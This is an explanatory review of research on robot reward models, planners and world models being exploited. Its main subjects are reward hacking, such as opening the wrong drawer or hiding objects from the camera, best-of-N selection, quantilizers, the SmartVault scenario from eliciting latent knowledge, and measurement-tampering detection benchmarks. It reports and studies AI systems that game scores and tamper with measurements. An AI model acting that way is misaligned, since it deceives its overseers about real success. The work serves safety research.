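| Robometer on re-rendered frames | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the real arm, training on Robometer led to 14.2 points more wrong-object failures than training on the true signal. The 95% interval, about 4 to 25 points, excludes zero but leaves the size of the increase uncertain.

The problem isn't specific to Robometer. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced another reward model, RoboReward-8B. When Luo and colleagues trained against it, success rose by 5.9 points, and wrong-object failures rose by 11.6 points.

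In these cases, the reward model, Robometer, misread what the robot did. The robot opened a real drawer in full view, without tampering with the camera or the reward model. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. It apparently identifies the task as opening a drawer but doesn't distinguish which drawer.

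### Why good accuracy hid the fault

Robometer passed the two checks engineers usually run on a reward model. It gave successes higher scores than failures, and the policy's success rate rose during training.

The usual measure for the first check is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer got 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone, however, it got only 0.539, and against all other failures it got 0.914. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

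A(all failures) = λ · A(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) · A(other),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Here 72 of 424 failures did, so λ is 0.17 and

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76. A diamond recognizer could similarly look accurate if engineers tested it mostly on empty trays and grey pebbles, because being completely unable to tell cut glass from diamond would hardly affect its average.

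### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Fine-tuning usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

expected reward − β · KL(new policy ‖ starting policy),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the size of the penalty. If π₀(τ) is the probability that the starting policy produces attempt τ, and r(τ) is that attempt's reward, the best new policy gives it a probability of

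π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β).

High-scoring attempts therefore become more likely at the expense of low-scoring ones. The smaller β is, the stronger the effect. For a whole class of outcomes c, with probability p(c), the change under weak optimization (large β) is

d log p(c) / d(1/β) = E[r | c] − E[r].

An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the mean for all attempts. For the starting policy, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. The overall mean was low because most of the other attempts achieved little and scored about 0.18 on average. Wrong-object failures therefore became more common along with successes, even though they scored slightly lower.

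As a rough check, suppose every attempt received the mean score for its outcome. With β = 0.5, the first formula would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. The actual figures after training were 27% and 25%.

Under strong optimization, only the highest-scoring attempts matter. If most of these are wrong-object failures, they also replace successes, and the success rate falls. Luo and colleagues observed this in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of the random noise from which the policy generates its movements.

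A second task tested the formula's predictions. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the target. The decoy's score therefore had to be compared with the target's score, not with the mean score for all attempts. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube came from the second position.

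Before training, the team predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase in only one of three arrangements:

- With a near-red decoy in the second position, they rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, as predicted.
- With the target in the second position instead, they fell from 18% to zero.
- With the target back in the first position, but with training on both near-red and blue decoys, they also fell from 18% to zero. Robometer's scores depended more on which cube the robot stacked when the decoy was blue.

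The same comparison can serve as a check before training. Engineers run the starting policy once, label the outcomes, and see whether the reward model gives the suspicious failures a higher mean score than the attempts those failures would replace. The check's prediction was right in all nine of the team's studies, and the team made seven of those predictions in advance. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts. But engineers have to think of a suspicious outcome before they can label it, and they may not think of the one that training will find.

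### Scoring the scene again with other objects put back

Luo and colleagues propose removing whatever reward the robot earned by moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. After each attempt, the program copies the simulator's state and returns those objects to their original positions. It then renders the frames again and has Robometer score them. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back in its original position, so the robot earns no reward for opening it.

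This lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Training on these scores worked about as well as training on the simulator's true signal, as the table shows. In the stacking arrangement where the decoy had been a problem, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without returning the objects to their places did not help, so the effect comes from returning them.

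Simpler repairs failed. Setting the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved also penalized successful attempts, because the arm often nudged the other drawers. Subtracting the score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer still left wrong-object failures ranked above successes. Optimizing more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures.

Re-rendering resembles the tampering test that imagines removing one real diamond from the tray, since both alter the scene and check how the report changes. In a simulated tray task, the program would put the photograph and the cut glass back in the drawer before counting again. To do this, it would need to know which stones were glass, and a simulator with that information could count the diamonds directly. The method is therefore most useful when a simulator tracks the objects but nobody has written a reliable test of success.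 It requires a simulator during training, but the trained policy can then run on a real robot.

### Success that only the reward model reports

The policies in Luo and colleagues' study at least got better at the task, but policies that start from random movements can end up with a high reward and no success. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained such policies on 40 tasks in four simulation suites and on a real robot, using a vision-language model's estimate of progress as the only reward. For each task, they compared *perceived success*, based on the model's highest progress estimate, with *true success*, based on the highest real reward the policy reached.

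When GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 supplied the reward, failed policies usually got high success ratings from the model but almost never completed the task. SOLE-R1, the team's own reward model, more often failed by estimating so little progress that the policy had nothing to learn from. With SOLE-R1, policies succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini.

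The team also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause. The reward model had mistakenly detected success in 42% of the failures with GPT-5 and 38% of those with Gemini 3 Pro, but only 9% of those with SOLE-R1. Each percentage is based on few cases because the 100 attempts covered all the reward models. The general-purpose models mistook hidden objects for lifted ones, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

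Most of these errors are misreadings, but some come close to tampering. According to Schroeder and colleagues, policies learned to place the camera or the objects so that the model confidently reported success. One of the robot's two cameras is on its wrist, so moving the arm changes the view. A policy that moves the arm to hide an object does much the same as the robot hand in 2017. The paper does not report how often this happened, and a wrist camera also moves during normal work, so it is hard to tell how much of the exploitation was tampering.

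The reward model SOLE-R1 was trained partly on simulated videos in which the robot makes random mistakes. A version trained only on expert videos, some with sections played backwards, was easier to exploit. Policies trained with that version learned to hover near the target, line objects up without finishing the task, or keep their failures out of view.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) plots predicted and actual success during training. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and fit it over a peg, and a vision-language model judged each attempt. Over five runs, the predicted reward rose steadily, but the policy never completed the task. The model often labeled attempts successful too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the policy learned to produce this misreading repeatedly.

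Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes only the instruction given to the reward model. A second model proposes new wordings, and the program keeps a wording if it reduces errors on clips from a few expert demonstrations. In a task with a can, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of real successes that the model recognized also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Some of the chosen instructions are inaccurate. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceives it that way.

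The figure of zero comes from the same clips that the program used to choose the wording. Those clips show experts, whereas a policy in training fails in ways that no expert would. The new instruction still helped on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the policy's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to that of a policy trained on true success.

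Lee and colleagues provide the broadest survey of such mistakes. They asked 22 vision-language models to score 2,831 videos of real robots from 1 to 5, and people checked the correct scores. The best model, RoboReward-8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. The team also describes individual errors by the Gemini model:

- It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed.
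- It gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer.
- It gave 5 out of 5 for putting a toy monkey on a towel when the gripper was still holding the monkey above it.

The model's description of the first video included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. The model seems to have filled in what usually happens next.

In training on a real robot, success at opening the drawer rose from 10% to 90% with human rewards, 80% with RoboReward-8B and 45% with the Gemini model. On the monkey task, it rose from 5% to 75%, 50% and 10%, respectively. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The results show that misreadings slow learning, but not that the policies learned to exploit them. Errors unrelated to the policy's behaviour could also slow learning, as could successes that the model failed to recognize.

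Lee and colleagues also found in simulation that more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This is compatible with the drawer result, where RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-object failures the same mean score, 0.95, and training against it did raise the success rate. A team that tracked only that rate would not have noticed the increase in wrong-object failures.

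### From trained policies to planners

The policies in these experiments choose movements directly, without a schema or an explicit search over plans. Planners should still face the same recognizer errors, because systems such as VisualPredicator use the same kind of vision-language model. If Robometer supplied the labels in a planner's training log, the planner could learn that pulling the upper drawer opens the middle one, and then pull whichever drawer was easier to reach. A recognizer might confuse drawers less often if it receives a labelled crop of each object, as VisualPredicator's does.

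Policies and planners discover perception errors differently. A policy has to make the mistake during training and receive a reward for it. A planner can choose a mistaken plan it has never tried, but only if its world model predicts that the plan will score well. A planner also picks the highest-scoring plan, which makes it more like the strongly optimized policies. In a second drawer study, where Luo and colleagues used a different starting policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. A planner choosing among accurate predictions of those videos would usually have opened the wrong drawer.

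Some teams already train policies on videos generated by a learned world model and scored by a learned judge, so a policy could exploit errors in either one. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in its world model by replaying recorded actions in it. When the model was fine-tuned on expert demonstrations alone, it generated a success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. Adding recordings of the policy's own attempts, including its failures, reduced this to 1 of 20. The result shows that the model had overpredicted success, but not that a policy had exploited this.

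Other papers warn that exploitation can happen in such systems. *WoVR* (2026) describes how errors accumulate in a long imagined video until it shows a false success, which training then reinforces. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) notes that a policy may find imagined videos that look plausible but break the laws of physics and fool the vision-language model that judges them. Its remedy is to generate the video a second time and discard the attempt if the judge no longer reports a success. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead reduces the reward for segments that the world model seems to have hallucinated.

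There is direct evidence of exploitation by planners that search inside a learned world model. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that look for actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image, as RoboJEPA does. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 best, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. In a task where an agent has to pass through a door into another room, the plan after 11 rounds reached the goal in 56% of problems. The final plan reached it in only 39%, even though its predicted result was closer to the goal.

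Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and measured how often the final plan failed on problems that an earlier plan had solved. This rate was at least 14% in seven combinations, and 52% in one of them. Bad plans were hard to detect from the predictions, because their predicted endings looked as realistic as those of good plans.

In the door task, the bad plans exploited an error in the training data, where the recorded positions disagreed with the images. This is similar to the display beside the tray. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success to 82%. Tian and colleagues reached 76% without correcting the data. They trained a small network to work out the actions from the predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions differed from the network's output.

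These planners exploit errors in the world model's predictions, which differs from both tampering and misreading. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the distance to the goal image distinguished successes from failures on Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The distance had an AUROC of 0.94 when computed from the real final images, but only 0.54, hardly better than guessing, when computed from the images the model had predicted. In one case, the model predicted that a door would open fully, but it stayed half open.

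In the tray example's terms, the predicted count was wrong but the recognized count would have been right. A robot with this problem can discover its mistake by looking at the result, but that doesn't help a robot that opens the wrong drawer because of Robometer, which is also wrong about the real outcome.

Some of these planners' failures come from incomplete search rather than exploitation. Jia and colleagues found that in 19 of 25 failures on their version of the door task, a known correct route would have scored higher with the planner than the route it chose, but the search had never tried it.

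*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a more general argument. It calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better in the real environment. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from, but also derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid a weaker form of exploitation. A wrong ranking may do little harm, so the proof doesn't show how harmful exploitation will be in practice.

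None of these studies shows a planner exploiting a learned goal classifier, the case most like the tray robot. This is weak evidence of safety because most of their planners compare features with a goal image and have no classifier to exploit. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) comes closest. It trains a network on real images to estimate how many frames separate a state from the goal, and uses the estimate to score plans. With one published world model, the network's average error was 10.4 frames on real states and 18.0 on imagined ones. Training the network on both kinds of state reduced these errors to 7.4 and 8.2 frames.

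## Will stronger search find more of the recognizer's mistakes?

In the drawer experiments, training on a recognizer's scores made the failures that the recognizer misread more common. A planner can have the same effect without training, by comparing many plans. Suppose the tray robot correctly predicts how the tray will look after each plan, has the recognizer count the diamonds in each predicted scene, and carries out the plan with the highest count. That plan may win because it puts many diamonds on the tray or because the recognizer overcounts what is there. The more plans the robot compares, the more likely it is to find one that makes the recognizer overcount.

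### Picking the best of many

Suppose the recognizer grossly overcounts one plan in 10,000, for example because the plan arranges cut glass in a way that looks like ten diamonds. If such errors are independent, the chance that a search over n plans includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

Suppose the recognizer overcounts objects in one plan out of 10,000. A search that checks 100 random plans has a 1% chance of finding an overcounted one, and a search that checks 100,000 has almost a 100% chance. A robot that can take any of ten actions at each step has 100,000 possible five-step plans. If the overcount is higher than any correct count, the robot chooses an overcounted plan whenever it finds one.

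More search also finds better plans among those the recognizer counts correctly. Suppose one plan in 50 puts two diamonds on the tray and scores 2. The other plans put none there, but the overcounted ones score 10 and the rest score 0.

| Plans compared | Chance of finding an overcounted plan | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
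| 100 | 1.0% | 1.82 | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.76 | 1.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.06 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.00 | less than 0.001 |

The average true count peaks at 1.94, with about 260 plans. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while the tray gets emptier.

The calculation depends on both assumptions. Errors may not be independent, because they often cluster. If only one room in 10,000 contains any cut glass, a robot in that room may find a glass plan almost at once, but a robot in another room will never find one, however long it searches. Planners that refine their best plans, like those Tian and colleagues tested, also make errors cluster. Such a planner might draw 300 plans in its first round, with only a 3% chance that any of them is overcounted. But if it finds an overcounted plan, it will sample similar plans in the next round, and many of them may share the error.

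A planner that only picks from plans sampled from a fixed policy can't search for exploits in this way. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, every plan it returns is one the policy would sometimes have produced anyway. Its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the policy produces one and how many plans the planner samples.

The size of the errors matters as well. Suppose the recognizer's errors and the plans' true counts both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one diamond. The highest-scoring of 100 plans scores about 3.5 diamonds above the average plan, and the highest-scoring of 100,000 scores about 6.2 above. In both cases, half of that advantage is real on average. As the robot searches more, it overestimates its chosen plan by more, but it also gets more diamonds. Stronger search reduces the true count only if overcounted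 plans displace good ones at the very top of the ranking.

### Robots that choose among candidates

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on simulated robots. At each decision, a policy generated up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier, itself a simulator, predicted the next five control steps for each sequence and scored them for safety and progress. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

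The team added errors to the verifier but not to the world the robot acted in. In one condition, they added random noise to the predicted object positions, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction, which is much like a recognizer misreading imagined scenes. In two other conditions, the verifier's simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands.

Across 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, more search helped slightly. Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of attempts that completed the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, and lowered the share that broke a safety rule from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate verifier and 75 candidates, 49.8% of attempts completed the task safely and 4.5% broke a safety rule. The errors eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible reduction in safety violations.

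To isolate the verifier's mistakes, Khattar and colleagues also applied a rule that discards every candidate the verifier predicts to be unsafe. Any unsafe choice under this rule is one the verifier missed. With noisy positions, there were 95 such choices with 5 candidates and 161 with 75. Part of the increase may arise because the team left out decisions where the rule discarded every candidate. There were 268 of these with 5 candidates and none with 75.

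The robot did much worse on some tasks with more candidates. When it had to hand over a soda can, it completed the task safely in 50% of attempts with 5 candidates, but in 10% with 75. Each figure comes from ten attempts, though, and the team picked this example after seeing the results.

Khattar and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Bakshi and Bose, which is closer to the tray robot because its planners used rewards learned from human preferences. Planning with these rewards reduced the true return by up to 76%, and choosing the best of several candidates could be worse than taking a single action.

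### Should an agent maximize its own evaluations?

Alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that nobody should build a planner like this. He criticizes designs in which one part of an agent proposes plans with the sole aim of getting high grades from another part. Such an agent benefits from any plan the grader overrates, even if the grader is a function inside the agent that nothing can physically tamper with. Turner expects the same problem with goals as simple as petting dogs or planting flowers, and concludes that the design is at fault rather than the goal.

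The essay's alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves. The essay compares two children, one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and one who wants to work hard. As they get smarter, the first child learns what sways his mother's ratings, which is of no use to the second. The second child can still misjudge a plan, but he isn't looking for plans he would misjudge.

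TurnTrout reports usually considering at most three plans, and says most of the work of planning is in coming up with them. One commenter gives a reason an agent might choose to plan this way. If it can consider what a planning method would lead to, it can foresee that ranking every possible plan would probably select one that fools its own judgement. It would then reject that method because it wants diamonds.

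Other commenters were not convinced. One replied that planning is probably too useful to give up, so someone has to find out how to get its benefits safely. Another argued that an agent that considers only a few plans still picks the best of them, as people do, and people still fall for scams and cults. This commenter added that a very capable AI might need to search as much as a whole society does, and would then come across dangerous ideas about as often, and worried that an AI that doesn't maximize would lose out to one that does. TurnTrout answered that maximizing over all plans wastes computing power, because the agent has to defend its grader against its own search.

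Another objection is that a capable planner creates the selection pressure itself and cannot recognize it as harmful. If the agent's values count cut glass as diamond, the agent will see the glass as an easy source of diamonds rather than a trap.

The tray example supports each side in a different case. If the robot's world model represents the photograph as a photograph, TurnTrout's distinction determines whether the robot has a reason to use it. A robot that maximizes the recognizer's count has one, while a robot that values diamonds does not.

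Asking what a planning method would lead to doesn't help if the robot's own concept of a diamond includes cut glass. The robot would predict "many diamonds", repeating the mistake in its original evaluation. Its habits may offer some protection if it learned them by fetching real diamonds, because it would rarely think of plans that require different steps, such as fetching glass from another room. But those habits wouldn't help if the glass were in the same drawer as the diamonds and there were more of it.

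Searching less reduces the damage. If one plan in 10,000 is overcounted, a robot that considers three plans at a time chooses an overcounted plan in 0.03% of its decisions, while a robot that ranks 100,000 does so in nearly all of them. At a thousand decisions a day, the three-plan robot still has a 26% chance of making at least one such mistake each day. That risk hardly matters for a tray, but it matters a great deal if a single mistake is irreversible. The robot also needs a way to generate good plans in the first place, because three plans drawn at random would include a two-diamond plan only 6% of the time.

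When a commenter asked how to produce the second kind of child, TurnTrout referred to another essay, which describes how training might produce an agent that values diamonds. Engineers who write a planner to maximize a count can't rely on this, because their code maximizes the count regardless of what the recognizer has learned.

### Choosing less sharply

Another commenter objected that realistic planners don't always pick the highest-scoring plan. Because they are uncertain, they choose randomly, with a higher probability for plans that score higher. A common version of this rule, called softmax, makes the probability of each plan proportional to e^(β × score), where a larger β favours high scores more strongly.

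Khattar and colleagues tried this with 75 candidates. No single β was best for every kind of error. With the best β for each, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the verifier's arm responded too weakly, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, and only from 44.5% to 45.8% when positions were noisy.

Softmax works badly when the overcounts are large. Among 100,000 plans for the tray, about 10 are overcounted and score 10, 2,000 bring two diamonds, and the rest bring nothing. The robot chooses a two-diamond plan at most about 7% of the time, whatever the value of β. If β is large, it mostly chooses overcounted plans, and if β is small, it mostly chooses plans that bring nothing.

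A *quantilizer* avoids this problem by using only the order of the scores, not their size. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a person, would produce each plan. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top-scoring plans that make up a fraction q of D's total probability, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to D. With q = 1 it imitates the source, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the plans the source might produce.

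If every plan on the tray is equally likely under D, the results are:

| Fraction kept (q) | Plans kept | Chance of choosing an overcounted plan | Average true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 1.80 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100% | 0 |

With q = 1%, the robot can consider all 100,000 plans and still get nearly two diamonds on average.

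Taylor also proved a limit on the harm. A quantilizer chooses any given plan at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. For a cost c that is never negative, it follows that

average cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under D.

According to MIRI, picking from the top 10% therefore does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution. On the tray, the average overcount under D is 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 diamonds, so with q = 1% it can be at most 100 times that, or 0.1. The example reaches this limit, with an average score of 2.08 and an average true count of 1.98.

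Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved a similar result for language models that draw N answers and use a reward model to choose one. They measure success by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. Let ε be how often the reward model is wrong about which of two ordinary answers is better. For choosing the highest-scoring answer, their bound on the loss includes a term that grows like N × ε × log(1/ε). For picking at random from the top 1/M of answers, which is the quantilizer's rule with q = 1/M, the term is M × ε, so drawing more answers no longer makes the bound worse.

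Sriraman and Block also proved that taking the best answer does about as well if N is well chosen, and they expect people to keep using that simpler method. The results on the tray are similar, with 1.94 diamonds for the best of 260 plans and 1.98 for the quantilizer. But someone has to choose N or q, and the right choice depends on how often the recognizer errs, which the engineers may not know.

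### Where the quantilizer's guarantee stops

The bound limits only the average harm from one choice, so it protects less than it may seem to. A robot that makes a hundred separate choices, each with a 1% chance of picking an overcounted plan, has a 63% chance of picking at least one. MIRI notes that standard quantilizers behave badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

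*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can understate the true result. Without that limit, undercounts could cancel out overcounts in the base distribution, so the average error would look small even though a quantilizer selects mostly the overcounts. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. If only the overcounts have a limit, either imitation or maximization has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

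Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer was assumed not to want. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three games, they did better at what the designer wanted than agents trained to maximize the score. Compared with agents that imitated all the demonstrations, however, they did much better only in a hopping game with q = 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two games.

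Choosing the base distribution is another difficulty. TurnTrout asks whether any choice of q would select mostly plans that make diamonds if all possible plans were equally likely. In the tray example, one does, but only because good plans are 200 times as common as overcounted ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests using a model trained on human actions as the base distribution. It concludes that a quantilizer becomes more powerful only by choosing actions that are less typical of people, which also weakens the safety guarantee. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the base distribution, and are useful when that distribution is safe and the task doesn't require strong selection.

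### Making the recognizer harder to fool

Engineers can also try to remove the mistakes. In *adversarial training*, they search for changes to training images that make the recognizer err, then train it on the changed images with the correct labels. This can make an image classifier's errors more sensible. If someone keeps altering a picture of a cat until a classifier thoroughly trained this way labels it a dog, the picture often starts to look like a dog to people too. If a planner used a recognizer like that, searching for higher counts might lead it to real diamonds.

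By the selection calculation, keeping the chance of finding an overcounted plan at 1% requires the recognizer's error rate to fall in proportion as the number of plans grows. One error in 10,000 is low enough for a search over 100 plans, but a search over 100,000 needs one in ten million. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, engineers would need to test the recognizer on about 30 million independent scenes without a single gross overcount.

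The tests also have to include scenes that a robot could create by rearranging objects. Standard tests of adversarial robustness let an attacker change each pixel only slightly, but rearranging objects can change the whole image. A recognizer that withstands small pixel changes may still mistake cut glass for diamonds.

The robot reward models of 2026 are not yet that reliable. Schroeder and colleagues made their model harder to exploit by training it on videos of mistakes, but even RoboReward-8B, the most accurate model in Lee and colleagues' comparison, could not distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one. The policies in those experiments found the reward models' mistakes by trial and error, and a planner with a good world model could search for them much faster.

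How robust a recognizer needs to be also depends on how the rest of the system uses it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model when it is optimized against the helper's output than when its goal is largely independent of that output. The risk also rises if the main system is more capable and has more computing power to search for an exploit. A recognizer could therefore be robust enough to check the tray after the robot has finished, but not to score 100,000 plans beforehand.

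## Can tampering be detected from inside a model?

A world model that predicts camera images accurately must account for tampering. To predict that the camera will show ten diamonds once the robot slides the photograph into view, the model must use information about the photograph somewhere in its computation, even if it outputs only an image. If engineers could read that information, they could reject the plan without building a better recognizer or limiting the search.

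### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high score from that model. This score corresponds to the recognized count in the tray example. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and the highest-scoring one may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

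The proposed remedy is a *reporter*, an extra network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the simplest plan is to train the reporter on those and hope it also answers correctly in the others. But two very different reporters would fit the training answers equally well.

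- The **direct translator** finds the part of the predictor's computation that represents the diamond and translates it into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would conclude.

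Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a flawless picture of it in front of the camera. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". In the training situations people can see the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favor either. If people get some of the training answers wrong, the human simulator fits the data better, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's theory of button presses fit better than the theory of strawberries. A planner that relied on the human simulator would again gain by fooling people.

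Christiano and his co-authors looked for a training rule that would favour the direct translator. One candidate penalizes complexity, since the human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only the meaning of a few concepts. But the translator becomes more complex as the predictor's concepts differ more from ours. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, finding "diamond" in its computation might take a longer program than imitating a person. Another candidate compares the answers for two nearly identical situations where a person would notice the tampering in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, and the inconsistency would look suspicious. It could still learn to make its answers consistent, although this might take more computation than answering honestly.

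Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however training shapes the predictor, so they rejected a proposal if they could think of a single counterexample. A rejected method may still work on most real networks. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at about 50%.

### Four datasets with faked successes

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turned the problem into an experiment. Each case has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. *Measurement tampering* means interfering with the measurements so that they all indicate the outcome when it did not occur. The task is to distinguish *real positives*, where the measurements are all positive and the outcome occurred, from *fake positives*, where they are all positive but it did not occur.

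Each dataset has two parts, both made up of texts and their measurement results. The *trusted set* contains simple cases in which every measurement matches the truth. The *untrusted set* contains harder cases, including some fake positives, and for these the detector's training data include the measurements but not the truth. Engineers would be in this position if they had watched the tray robot fetch stones in ways they understood and then let it make plans they couldn't follow.

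The first dataset is a miniature SmartVault written in Python. A list called the vault starts with a diamond object in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run a few lines of code, and three measurements check the vault for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in its printed description. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. Roger and colleagues generated the code from 29 easy templates, which never produce fake positives, and 76 hard ones. The dataset has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% real positives.

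The second dataset contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's answers about what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. The ground truth is GPT-4's answer to whether the money is really in the account. Two kinds of story make the task harder. In some, the AI earns its money by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering but isn't. In others, an outsider tries to make a successful AI look like a failure.

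The third is highly artificial. Each example gives a text and a list of conditional edits, such as "if the text is technical, add a reference to an action movie". The last edit on the list adds positive emotions, predictions and a movie reference, and the question is whether the text meets the condition for that edit. GPT-4 checks the edited text for these three things, but other edits on the list may have added them too.

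In the fourth dataset, the question is whether a short program is correct, and the measurements are the results of five to ten tests. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first passes tests on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nothing has interfered with the tests, so in the terms of the tray example this is a misreading rather than tampering. Redwood acknowledges in its follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, that it has no precise definition that would settle whether a dataset has the structure of tampering.

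### How the detectors work

All the methods start from a pretrained language model with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, depending on the dataset. Most methods first train this model on both sets to predict each measurement and whether all the measurements will be positive. The trained model is called the *measurement predictor* and corresponds to the predictor in the SmartVault. It predicted measurements well for the vault and the stories, with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and less well for the text edits and the programs, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.84.

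One simple baseline trains a new language model on the trusted set alone, in the hope that it learns to recognize the outcome rather than the measurements. A second uses the measurement predictor's confidence that all measurements will be positive, which may be lower when the measurements have been tampered with.

The more elaborate methods mostly train a *probe*, a linear classifier that takes as input the numbers the measurement predictor computes just before its final prediction.

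- **Probing for evidence of tampering** uses the cases in which the measurements contradict each other. If one check finds a diamond and another doesn't, something odd has happened. The probe learns to tell these cases from trusted ones. Engineers then apply it to cases where all the measurements are positive, and treat those that resemble the contradictory ones as fakes.
- **Dirtiness probing** trains the probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives. The untrusted ones include real and fake positives, but the fakes may be stranger, in which case the probe will be more confident about them.
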